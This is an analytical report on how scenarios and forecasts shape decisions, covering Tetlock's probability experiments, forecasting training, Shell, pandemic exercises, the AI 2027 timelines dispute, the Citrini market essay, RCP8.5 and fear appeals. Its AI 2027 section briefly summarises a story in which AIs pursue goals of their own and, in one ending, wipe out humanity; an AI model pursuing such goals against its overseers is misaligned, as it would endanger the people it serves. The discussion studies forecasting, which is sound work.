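More scenarios do not always help. Philip Tetlock collected experts' political predictions for almost twenty years and described the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Around the time of a referendum on whether Quebec should leave Canada, he asked some of the experts whether the country would break up. Their probabilities for the possible answers added up to 1, as they should when exactly one answer must be right.

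Tetlock then split these answers into more specific ones, with different election and referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility. The experts gave each one a probability. As Collins explains in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the total of these probabilities rose to 1.58 on average. It was highest, at 2.09, among the experts Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and doubt grand theories. Foxes were usually more accurate than hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything. But they could find a reason to take almost every possibility seriously, while hedgehogs dismissed the ones that did not fit their theory.

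Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 100% does not remove the distortion. Suppose an expert gives Canada an 80% chance of staying together and a 20% chance of breaking up. Asked about six separate ways it could break up, she gives each a 10% chance. These add up to 60%, which brings her total to 140%. After rescaling, the chance of a break-up is 60/140, or about 43%, more than twice her original estimate. Collins reports that after splitting and rescaling, the foxes' forecasts were no more accurate than the hedgehogs'.

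Tetlock ran a similar exercise on the Japanese economy. The economist Bryan Caplan discussed both exercises for Econlib (2006). He noted that the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, and that foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. He concluded that consultants who sell scenarios as a cure for overconfidence are overconfident about their own method.

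This criticism is fair for anyone who uses scenarios to produce probabilities. It applies less to planners in Wack's tradition, who use scenarios to test plans. But if officials leave a workshop believing every danger is more likely than they had thought, they may spend too much on all of them, even when nobody there mentioned a probability.

### Forty-five minutes of training

A much larger experiment found that training in scenario thinking made forecasts more accurate. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years of the intelligence agency's tournament that produced the superforecasters. In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

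Scenario training taught people to think of more possible futures and lay them out as decision trees. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence. Some people in each group worked alone, some alone but able to see others' forecasts, and some in teams.

The team used the original version of the Brier score, which adds the squared errors for every possible answer. For a yes-or-no question, this gives twice the score described at the start of this report, so the worst possible score is 2. The table averages the first-year scores of the three ways of working, for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

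| Training | Forecasts made in the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario training | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability training | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Across the whole year, people with scenario training did better than those with no training but worse than those with probability training. Most of the benefit of scenario training came in the first week of a question, perhaps because people had little news to go on and gained more from thinking about what might happen. In the last week, teams with scenario training did slightly worse than untrained teams (0.24 against 0.22, where lower is better).

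The evidence that both courses helped is stronger than the evidence that one was better than the other. The researchers later reanalysed the first year, counting only people who had answered more than 30 questions. In that analysis, probability training improved scores by 10% and scenario training by 11%, which was not a meaningful difference.

Tetlock was one of the researchers behind these results, which seem to contradict his earlier ones, but the course dealt directly with the problem he had found. It included warnings against predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios, and giving probabilities that added up to more than 1. Nobody tested scenario training without those warnings, so they may account for much of the benefit. People who want to forecast with scenarios should at least check that their probabilities don't add up to more than 1.

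Accurate forecasters are not necessarily well prepared. In September 2011 the tournament's forecasters had to estimate the chance that government forces would be involved in a deadly clash in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters began at about 20%, the usual rate for a period of that length, and lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, equivalent to a steady forecast of about 15%. Untrained people working alone did better, scoring 1.31, equivalent to a steady forecast of about 19%. A coast guard could reasonably have rehearsed for such a clash at either probability, but its officers could not have learned what to do from either figure.

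### Overconfidence, framing and flexibility

Supporters of scenario planning say it makes people less sure of a single future. The management researcher Paul Schoemaker tested this in 1993. He thought that because people believe coherent stories too readily, several such stories about different futures should counteract their overconfidence in any one forecast. In his experiments, business students estimated ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share, and gave wider ranges after using scenarios.

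Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite in 1996. Their psychology students forecast figures such as the world's population five decades ahead, and became more confident after reading one or more scenarios. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) suggests two possible reasons for the disagreement. Unlike Schoemaker, Kuhn and Sniezek had a comparison group that saw no scenarios. Schoemaker's students were also more familiar with the topics they were forecasting.

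Researchers have also tested whether scenario planning reduces framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently, for example as lives saved instead of lives lost. *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) found, in an experiment with 252 graduate management students, that scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But the students rated the quality of their own decisions, and people who have just spent hours on a method may think well of it.

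To get evidence from people who make such decisions for a living, Phadnis and colleagues ran day-long workshops for a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal transport agency. Company executives, government planners and other experts judged whether to invest in particular roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. Each expert spent the morning on one scenario, and in the afternoon they all compared their conclusions across three or four.

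The experts changed many of their judgements but were about as confident overall as before. At the port, they changed about 70% of their judgements, while their average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. At the federal agency, 27 experts chose among four ways of investing, which ranged from paying for specific projects now to setting money aside for later decisions. Recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50% of the total, and those for the two most flexible options rose from 20% to 34%.

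This is the best evidence here that scenarios can change real planning decisions in the way planners intend, but it is limited. Every expert went through the workshop, so there was no comparison group to show what a day of ordinary discussion would have done. The organisers also led a discussion about which investments would be useful in most of the scenarios, which may have encouraged people to choose flexible options. Nobody knows yet whether the flexible choices were better.

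### Anchoring on one future

The same workshops showed how strongly a single scenario can influence people. The researchers assigned experts to scenarios at random, then at midday asked again for their views on each investment. They wanted the experts' real recommendations, whatever future they expected, but the answers moved towards the scenario each expert had just discussed. At the port, 63% of the changes of mind about investments that had looked useful in the expert's scenario were in the investment's favour, and 69% of those about investments that had looked wasteful were against it. Experts who had been certain of their original view changed it about half as often as average.

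In *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings paper, Montgomery and Nelson (2020) warn that officials may fixate on one scenario even when they have several. Frightening scenarios are a particular problem because fear can lead people to ignore how unlikely something is. They cite the neuroscientist Nancy Kanwisher, who noted that 90% of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 began with a surprise attack on the United States, although one was very unlikely. Planning for a surprise attack encouraged the military to keep its missiles ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely.

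Ignoring unlikely events is also risky. Montgomery and Nelson point out that before 11 September 2001, American agencies had warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons but thought such a plot too unlikely to act on. They favour scenarios, as long as planners use a varied set and keep them close to what technology and organisations can do.

Giving people both an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario can make their decisions worse. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019), in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, asked people to forecast demand for a product and decide how much of it to make. Some saw only past sales, and others also read one scenario of each kind. The scenarios made people less overconfident but moved their production decisions further from the best ones, a harm that measuring overconfidence alone would have missed. People tended to concentrate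 on whichever scenario matched the latest movement in sales and neglect the other.

One scenario can also change how people read another. In *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, Goodwin, Gönül and colleagues found that people asked what would happen in a best-case scenario gave more optimistic forecasts if they had also seen a worst case. Logically, the worst case should have made no difference, because it described different conditions. Bias can also enter while people are writing the scenarios. According to *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning*, reading real but one-sided views of the business world changed the scenarios that managers and students then developed. An official who opens an AI workshop with a talk about catastrophe, or about economic growth, may therefore influence every scenario the participants write.

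### Shell and the oil shock

Companies took up scenario planning largely because of Shell. Its planners had prepared managers for a steep rise in oil prices before the shock of October 1973, and the company became known for responding well. By 1981, according to a survey cited by Phadnis and colleagues, 38% of the thousand largest American companies used scenarios.

Wack's own account was more modest. He found that no more than a third of Shell's main decision-making centres were acting on the scenarios. The others had found them interesting but had not changed what they did. Wack concluded that planners had to start from what managers already believed, and he redesigned the scenarios to challenge those beliefs. Shell's planners foresaw the kind of shock that came, but it is much harder to show how far their scenarios improved the company's results.

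Shell's later exercise about oil at $16 a barrel also looks impressive, because prices did collapse in early 1986. But to judge the method, we would need to know how often Shell's managers rehearsed for events that never happened, and what the rehearsals cost.

We would also need to know about other companies. Suppose 20 large companies each have a 10% chance of being well prepared for a shock by luck alone. The chance that at least one is well prepared is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Business writers would then study that company and find something unusual about how it planned. Companies that used scenarios and did badly would attract less attention.

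Comparing many companies gives only weak evidence about whether scenario planning improves judgement. Phadnis and colleagues describe a 2001 study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may have more money to spend on planners. Companies also rarely publish how they make decisions, and a good decision can turn out badly for reasons nobody could have foreseen.

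Reviews of the research have not settled the question. Phadnis and colleagues found only three experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement, all with students, and noted that two recent surveys of the field mentioned no tests of whether it works. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, a later review, lists benefits such as better learning, fewer biases and better strategic options, but draws many of them from people who developed or promoted the method, including Wack and Schoemaker. In 2004, Schoemaker called the evidence for the method's usefulness "anecdotal".

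### Pandemic exercises before COVID-19

Governments had rehearsed for pandemics many times before 2020. In 2001 an American exercise called Dark Winter simulated a smallpox attack. According to Montgomery and Nelson, it showed that leaders did not understand biological attacks well, that hospitals could not take in a sudden wave of patients, and that state and federal governments would disagree about what to do. Within months the government had ordered enough smallpox vaccine for every American. But the attacks of 11 September and a series of letters containing anthrax came between the exercise and the order, so the exercise may have had little to do with the decision.

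Three more exercises took place shortly before COVID-19:

- *Clade X* (May 2018): the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security had former officials and politicians respond to an engineered virus.
- *Crimson Contagion* (January to August 2019): the US Department of Health and Human Services rehearsed for an influenza pandemic that began in China, with other federal agencies and 12 states.
- *Event 201* (October 2019): Johns Hopkins, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation had business and public health leaders respond to a new coronavirus.

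Crimson Contagion came closest to testing the actual response system. A draft report from October 2019 found that agencies were unsure who was in charge, that the response was underfunded, and that the country could not quickly make enough protective equipment. All three problems appeared again in spring 2020, when states bid against one another for masks.

The exercise had identified the right weaknesses, but officials had only about three months between the draft report and the first American cases. Even a government that acted at once could not have built mask factories in that time, but it could have settled who was in charge. The failure to fix the problems found in 2001 is harder to excuse, because governments had almost two decades to work on hospital capacity and on relations between the states and Washington.

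The response might have been worse without the exercises, since some officials had at least met their counterparts and practised working together. Researchers could compare the 12 states that took part in Crimson Contagion with the others, but those 12 were not chosen at random and may already have been more interested in preparing. A fairer test would offer the same exercise to a random half of the states or hospitals that wanted it, then check a year later how many in each half had bought the equipment and settled who would take charge.

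## What happens when a scenario is read as a prediction?

In Event 201, a pandemic exercise held in October 2019, an invented coronavirus killed 65 million people. A real coronavirus began to spread within three months, and people shared the figure as a forecast. In January 2020, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security said in a statement that the exercise was not a prediction. Participants in an exercise know that its scenario is hypothetical, but a published scenario also reaches people who see only its title or a newspaper's account of it, and they may mistake it for a forecast.

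Authors are sometimes partly to blame for the confusion. The group behind AI 2027 was trying to predict the future, although its members expected events to move more slowly than in their story. A 2026 essay about an economic crash opened with a statement that it was not a prediction, but share prices still fell the next day. Climate researchers designed a pathway to show how high emissions might go, and other people treated it as the expected future.

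### What AI 2027 claimed

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its AI agents are clumsy in 2025, take over most of the company's research during 2027, and soon produce superintelligence. China steals the technology and a race follows. In one ending AI wipes out humanity, and in the other people slow down and keep control.

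The website calls the story a "scenario forecast" and says, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." It also calls the story one of many possible futures, and compares the task to predicting how a third world war would go if it began in 2027. Readers who took the story as a prediction were therefore partly right, but they misjudged how confident the authors were, especially about the year.

The authors did not think every detail was likely either. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that they chose what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as whether governments would get involved, but had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For example, the AIs in the story come to want, for their own sake, things that are useful for almost any goal. Lifland recalled giving that outcome a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%, and he thought any other specific guess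 about an AI's goals would also be unlikely.

### Why the likeliest year can be a bad bet

AI 2027 places the arrival of superhuman AI in 2027 because that was the mode, the single most likely year. The median, the date by which there is a 50% chance that it has arrived, can be much later.

| Year | Chance of arriving that year | Chance of arriving by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
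| 2028 | 17% | 37% |
| 2029 | 15% | 52% |
| Later or never | 48%, spread thinly | |

The mode is 2027, because no other year has a higher chance. The median is 2029, when the running total passes 50%. Since 2027 has a 20% chance, the odds against it are 4 to 1, so this forecaster could name it as the most likely year and still bet heavily against it. Forecasts of new technology often have this lopsided shape, because arrival has an earliest possible date but no latest one.

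The way the authors wrote the story also pushed it towards an early date. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a response from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that they imagined the most plausible next step each time. Each step, taken alone, is most likely to finish on time, so a story written this way contains no delays, even though a project with many steps will probably have at least one.

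### What the authors believed, and what newspapers reported

*Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten, disclosed uncertainty about the date in its subtitle, "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Alexander, who helped write the story, explained that the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working. They kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the single most likely year, and because changing it would have been annoying. The other authors had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was roughly a one in five chance that things would go at least that fast.

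That was a fair description, but it was in a blog post, while the main website showed a large "2027" and a statement about predictive accuracy. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the site saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their mode and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". The note linked to their latest forecasts but did not state the medians.

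It did not prevent further confusion a few weeks later, when the group released a new forecasting model and several newspapers reported that a leading expert had pushed back his forecast for the end of humanity. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and the *Daily Mirror* were among those that compared the old mode with a new median. A mode and a median are different measures, so that comparison cannot show whether the forecast had moved later. Some newspapers also treated figures based on Lifland's assumptions as Kokotajlo's view.

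Kokotajlo's expected date had moved later, but by less than the comparison with 2027 suggested. The table shows both men's median forecasts for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task, a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI.

| Date of the forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
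| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The figures for April 2026 are approximate, because AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports only that these medians moved about a year and a half closer.

The AI Futures Project accepted part of the blame, admitting that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. A reader asked in the comments on *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* whether the group had contacted the newspapers. It had written to all of them, and one replied, denying that its article contained any mistake.

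The newspapers could have avoided their error, since the authors had published the correct comparison. But a group that puts a year in a scenario's title should expect most people to remember the year. The group's forecasts were also ambiguous, which the newspapers could not have resolved. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said it had never made clear whether it was predicting what would happen or what would happen if nobody deliberately slowed AI down. Some of the authors had assumed the second. All its forecasts now carry that condition, so they are conditional projections.

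### The dispute over the model

The website supports the story with several research papers and a computer model of when AI would become a superhuman programmer. The most thorough criticism came from a computational physicist who went through the model's code.

One part of the model extended the trend in METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI can complete. The forecasters gave a weight of roughly 40% to 45% to a version in which each doubling of task length took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. Infinitely many such doublings would take only 4.5/0.1 = 45 months, so the curve reaches infinity at that point and the formula gives no meaningful answers after it.

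This happens at 45 months wherever the curve starts. Another reader changed the starting point from tasks that take 15 minutes to ones that take 15 nanoseconds. The model's most likely date for a superhuman programmer was still 2026, although its median was 2035. The critic objected that so much depended on the 10% figure, for which the authors had given no range and little evidence. The critic also found that a graph the group had shared widely did not show a typical run of the model.

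Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded the point about the graph, dropped one of their arguments and paid the critic $500. They kept the accelerating curve, arguing that an AI that could do a 100-year project would need few new skills to do a 1,000-year one, so doublings should get easier at some point. They knew of no better model, and thought publishing a flawed one let others see their reasoning and improve on it. A revised version gave medians of 2029 and 2030, with a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman programmer by the end of 2027. Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2033 that July, partly because of the corrections.

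Other readers complained that the charts and code made personal judgement look like calculation. Lifland agreed that the model relied on many numbers chosen by judgement and that this was not prominent in the write-up. He was reluctant to add a disclaimer because he feared that people unfamiliar with this kind of forecasting would conclude that the model was useless. One defender said the group used the calculations to check that the story was consistent with known trends, and had never based its views on them.

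If that is right, the model was evidence that 2027 was possible, but much weaker evidence of how likely it was. A visitor who saw five research papers under the story could easily have thought the evidence was stronger. But the critic's objections were to the reasoning behind the date, and could not show that the date was too early. AI progress since then has been faster than the group's later models predicted.

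### Grading the story

One advantage of such a specific story is that people can check it. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared it with actual events, and the group added to the comparison in August.

| In the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns at a yearly rate of $18 billion by the end of 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
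| AI companies are worth $500 billion by June 2025 | OpenAI was worth $500 billion by October |
| China brings its AI projects together under state direction in mid-2026 | The authors saw no sign of it |
| China's best models are about six months behind in mid-2026 | About seven months |
| By mid-2026 the leading company can protect itself from criminal hacking groups and disloyal staff | The authors thought neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could |

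In February the authors estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% of the story's pace. They later raised the estimate to about 75%, and in August to between 70% and 90%. At 65%, the 33 months from publication to the end of 2027 would become about 51 months, so the events of late 2027 would happen in mid-2029.

The authors graded their own predictions, and the result depended on how they averaged the scores. Grouping similar predictions gave 58% to 66% in February, while counting each one separately gave an average of 75%. Using a single figure for pace also means counting every missed prediction as late. This makes sense for test scores, which nearly always rise, but less sense for the Chinese government's decisions, because a country that has not nationalised its AI industry may never do so. Still, few people writing about AI have made predictions precise enough to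 grade, and the authors reported their misses.

In November 2026 the forecasts changed sharply again. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put the AI-driven part of the speed-up five months ahead of the story. In February the group had listed a closely related measure among those running behind it. Even the group's most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given a speed-up this large by November under a 4% chance.

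All the authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning that an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. People read in January that the expert had changed his mind about 2027, but he has since changed it back.

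The January medians can still be reasonable despite this, and the 2027 date is still uncertain. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat below 50%, and worries that people have begun to treat superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He argues against plans that assume more time than that, and against plans that fail if the crucial events come later.

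### The essay and the stock market

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small investment research firm, Citrini Research, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". James van Geelen, who runs the firm, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor, wrote it, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. In the opening, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reproduces, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction" and say they hope to leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", investors' term for unlikely but very bad outcomes.

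The rest is written as a memo from June 2028. AI agents have replaced large numbers of office workers, unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38%. Companies use the money they save on wages to buy more AI, which leads to more layoffs. People who have lost well-paid jobs stop spending and can no longer pay their mortgages. Software companies fail because their customers' AI agents can write the same programs.

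On Monday the S&P 500 fell 1.0%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow Jones 1.7%, according to CommBank's *US stocks drop as investors weigh AI, tariff impact* (2026). Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

There were other causes. On Saturday President Trump had said a new import tariff would be 15%, up from the 10% announced the day before. Anthropic had also announced new programming abilities in Claude Code. IBM shares fell 13% after that announcement and pulled down the Dow, according to a market report reposted in juliachencoding's *Feb 23 2026* (2026). Horner (2026), in *Dow Drops 821 Points on AI, Tariff Concerns*, gave all three explanations.

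Commentators disagreed about which cause of the selling mattered most. *Global Intelligence Crisis Takes the Market Down* (DePorre, 2026) called the essay the primary reason, while an analyst quoted in CBS News' *Dow slides nearly 800 points as AI and tariff risks rattle investors* blamed worries about AI in general. The timing gives some support to both. *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* (Sosnick, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose, even though investors had known about the tariffs since Saturday. Software shares then fell, followed by financial shares. The essay had described trouble in both industries, but it had also been public before Monday's trading, since Sunday.

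Investors were nervous about AI before anyone had read the essay. Choe (2026), in *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again*, reported that on 12 February investors sold shares in companies that AI might displace, and the S&P 500 fell 1.6%. That was more than the 1% it fell on Monday 23 February. The essay probably made that Monday worse for some companies, but it can account for at most part of the fall, and nobody has separated its effect from other causes. A better test would compare the companies the essay named with similar ones it left out.

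Even if the essay caused the entire fall, investors could still have understood that it was a scenario and not a prediction. If they raised their estimate of the chance of a 38% crash by 2.7 percentage points, the expected value of shares would drop by 0.027 × 38%, or about 1%. An investor who had never considered that kind of crash might reasonably raise their estimate that much after reading a good account of how it could happen.

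Some accounts of the essay did disregard its disclaimer. Horner wrote that Citrini had "indicated" that AI could lead to 10% unemployment, as if this were a research finding. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) called the essay financial fiction, but then described it as predicting losses in private lending. *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, by the economist Paul Krugman, compared the episode to the 1938 radio broadcast of *The War of the Worlds*, which frightened some listeners despite several announcements that it was a drama. Media historians now think that newspapers greatly exaggerated the panic, and accounts of the essay's influence may be exaggerated too.

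The people who repeated the story without its conditions bear most of the responsibility for the misreading. The paper had stated its purpose plainly, but it could also have given a rough probability, which investors would have known how to use. "Left tail" means that the chance is small, but 1% and 15% are both small and would justify very different decisions.

### Citadel Securities' reply

Within days, the large trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal by Frank Flight, who mocked the idea that anyone could predict employment from a hypothetical scenario when economists struggle to forecast payrolls two months ahead. This would be a good objection to a forecast, but it has little force here because the essay said it was not making one.

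Flight's evidence about the present has a similar limit. Job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% from a year earlier, and workers' daily use of generative AI was stable. These figures suggest that mass displacement had not begun by early 2026, but they don't rule it out by 2028.

Flight's other arguments concern how the economy works. They are a proper test of a scenario because they address whether one step could lead to the next. AI that replaced most office workers would need vastly more computing power. That demand would raise the price of computing, and companies would stop replacing people once it cost more than wages. If AI makes companies more productive, they can also use what they save on wages to cut prices, invest, pay taxes or pay shareholders, and somebody spends most of that money. Flight argued that for demand to collapse as it does in the essay, wages would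 have to collapse and the owners of AI would have to spend nothing.

Lichtenberg also reported a reply based on the Engels' pause. This is the economic historian Robert Allen's name for a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when output per person in Britain rose while wages stood still. Bank of America's researchers had noticed something similar in America, where recent gains in productivity had gone mostly to profits. Total spending can hold up in an economy like that while many workers do badly. So Flight may be right that the essay's crash is implausible, but a government would still have reason to prepare for AI that holds down wages.

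### The climate pathway that became "business as usual"

Climate researchers argued for longer about a scenario called RCP8.5. It was one of four pathways, completed in 2011, that gave climate modellers common assumptions about greenhouse gases. The 8.5 is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. The designers took RCP8.5 from the upper end of published scenarios without climate policy, and said that the pathways were not forecasts.

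Researchers, officials and journalists often called the emissions scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual", as though it showed what would happen if governments did nothing new. In a 2020 commentary in *Nature*, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that this label was misleading. RCP8.5 led to nearly 5°C of warming by 2100 and generally required coal use to grow fivefold. They thought existing policies would lead to about 3°C.

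Reading a scenario as a prediction can exaggerate a policy's benefit. Suppose a new policy would hold warming to 2°C. It appears to prevent 3°C of warming when compared with RCP8.5, but it prevents 1°C when compared with the course that Hausfather and Peters thought the world was already on.

Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* the same year. They found that total carbon dioxide emissions between 2005 and 2020 were within 1% of those in the pathway, and thought it remained a useful guide to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended heavily on estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions were already falling below the pathway. Other defenders pointed out that the world could reach very high temperatures without burning as much coal as RCP8.5 assumes if the climate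 responded more strongly than expected or thawing soils released more carbon.

Both sides could accept some uses of RCP8.5 that don't require anyone to believe the pathway is likely. Engineers designing a sea wall to last a century may want to know whether it would survive an extreme case. Modellers also find it easier to separate the effects of greenhouse gases from natural variation when the gases rise a lot.

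The designers had warned readers, so most of the fault lies with those who relabelled their work. But the designers gave no probabilities, and a name like "RCP8.5" is meaningless to an outsider. Schneider had warned in the 2001 dispute that readers would supply their own odds if the experts did not, and many did so by calling RCP8.5 "business as usual".

The newest scenarios, which Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues designed for the next round of climate modelling, exclude emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5. The team judged that such emissions had become implausible because renewable energy is cheaper, governments have adopted climate policies and recent emissions have grown more slowly. They kept a high scenario, in which governments abandon some of those policies, and added a medium one that roughly continues present policies. A reader who wants to know where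 the world is heading can tell from names such as "High" and "Medium" which scenario to look at.

### Rejecting a risk because one story fails

Opponents of climate policy have used the retreat from RCP8.5 to cast doubt on climate warnings in general. This is the reverse of reading a scenario as a prediction, but both treat one scenario as if it represented a whole class of risk. Warming of 3°C would still do great damage, and the reasons to expect that much warming never depended on the fivefold increase in coal use in RCP8.5.

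Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI agents will cause a large blackout by 2030, and the story about the power company that kept quiet accounts for one percentage point of that. An engineer then proves that the attack in the story could not work. The chance of a blackout falls only to 19/99, or about 19%, because the other ways it could happen are unaffected. But people may feel that the danger has gone, because the story was the only version they had pictured.

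A flaw in one story counts against the others if they all need the step that failed. AI 2027 was wrong about the Chinese government's plans for 2026, but AI could automate AI research without any Chinese involvement. By contrast, if Flight is right that the price of computing would stop companies from replacing most office workers, that weakens every story about sudden mass unemployment, not just Citrini's. A critic who wants to dismiss a whole class of risk should look for a flawed step that all the stories share.

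Missed dates can mislead people in the same way. Suppose that, in the invented forecast above, 2027 ends without superhuman AI. The forecaster gave that outcome an 80% chance, yet many people would conclude that the forecast was wrong and the danger was over. If nothing else has changed, the chance for 2028 rises from 17% to 17/80, or about 21%, because arrival in 2027 has been ruled out. The median also moves from 2029 to 2030 or later. Unusually slow progress in 2027 would be a reason to lower the chance for 2028, but the missed date alone would not.

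### Labels, ranges and companion scenarios

A label helps most when people cannot easily separate it from the story. Citrini's disclaimer was in the first lines of the essay, and AI 2027's was at first in a blog post. People left out both disclaimers when they retold the stories, but they are more likely to repeat a title. If AI 2027 had been called "How superhuman AI could arrive by 2028", journalists could not have held it to a single year, though fewer people might have read it.

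Authors who have a date in mind can state its probability. AI 2027 could have said at the top that its authors saw about a one-in-five chance of events moving as fast as it describes, and that their medians ranged from 2028 to the early 2030s. Readers would then have known how surprised to be if 2027 passed without those events, and newspapers would have had the right number to compare with the new number. Authors who do not want to give odds can at least say whether they chose the scenario because it was likely or because it would be serious if it happened.

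Companion scenarios can correct a mistaken impression without using numbers. Experiments by Hirt and Markman suggest that a second plausible outcome makes people less sure of the first. But the companion has to differ on the point readers are likely to get wrong. AI 2027's two endings differ on whether humanity survives, but they share the same events until late 2027, so they do not make readers less sure of the date. A version in which the same technology arrived in 2035 would have done more to reduce their certainty. AI 2040 has a later date, but it presents a recommendation, so it does not show what a slower course of events would look like if nobody intervened.

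Climate researchers now have such a companion scenario in the medium scenario. A similar set for the economy could include Citrini's crash, a long period of stagnant wages, and a future in which new jobs replace the old ones. Presenting only the best and worst cases would be riskier, because Goodwin and colleagues found that people shown one of each tended to fix on whichever matched the latest news.

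## Do alarming messages lead people to prepare?

Frightening messages make people somewhat more likely to act, and they work better when they describe an action that would reduce the danger. Most of the evidence comes from health campaigns, where people can often protect themselves by getting vaccinated or tested. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares messages about preparing for AI risks with predictions or warnings of doom.

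### When fear leads to action

A "fear appeal" is a message that tries to persuade people by describing a threat. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992) to explain why some of these messages fail. In this model, people make two judgements.

People who receive an alarming message first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. They ignore the message if the threat seems trivial or remote. If it seems serious, they become afraid and consider whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could do it (self-efficacy). According to Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, people then try to control either the danger or their fear. Those who think the action would work and that they could do it go ahead. Others may avoid the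 subject, deny the danger or resent whoever frightened them.

A bank might warn its customers about criminals who use AI to copy a relative's voice and phone to ask for money, and suggest that each family agree on a password. Customers who think a password would expose an impostor, and that their parents would remember it, will probably choose one. If the bank says only that nobody can tell a copied voice from a real one, some customers will be just as frightened but will try not to think about it.

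### How well fear appeals work

Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, combined 127 articles covering 248 samples and 27,372 people. They compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. The frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour an average of 0.29 standard deviations towards what they recommended. If responses follow a bell curve, the typical person who saw a frightening message was closer to the recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

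Messages that told people they could act, or that acting would help, had an average effect of 0.43, against 0.21 for messages without this reassurance. So Witte was right that efficacy matters. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear without reassurance backfired, although some researchers had gone further than Witte and predicted that it would. *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), which Witte wrote with Mike Allen, had found the most defensive reactions when strong fear came with little reassurance. Both findings can be true, because some people may turn away from a message even though the average person moves slightly towards its advice.

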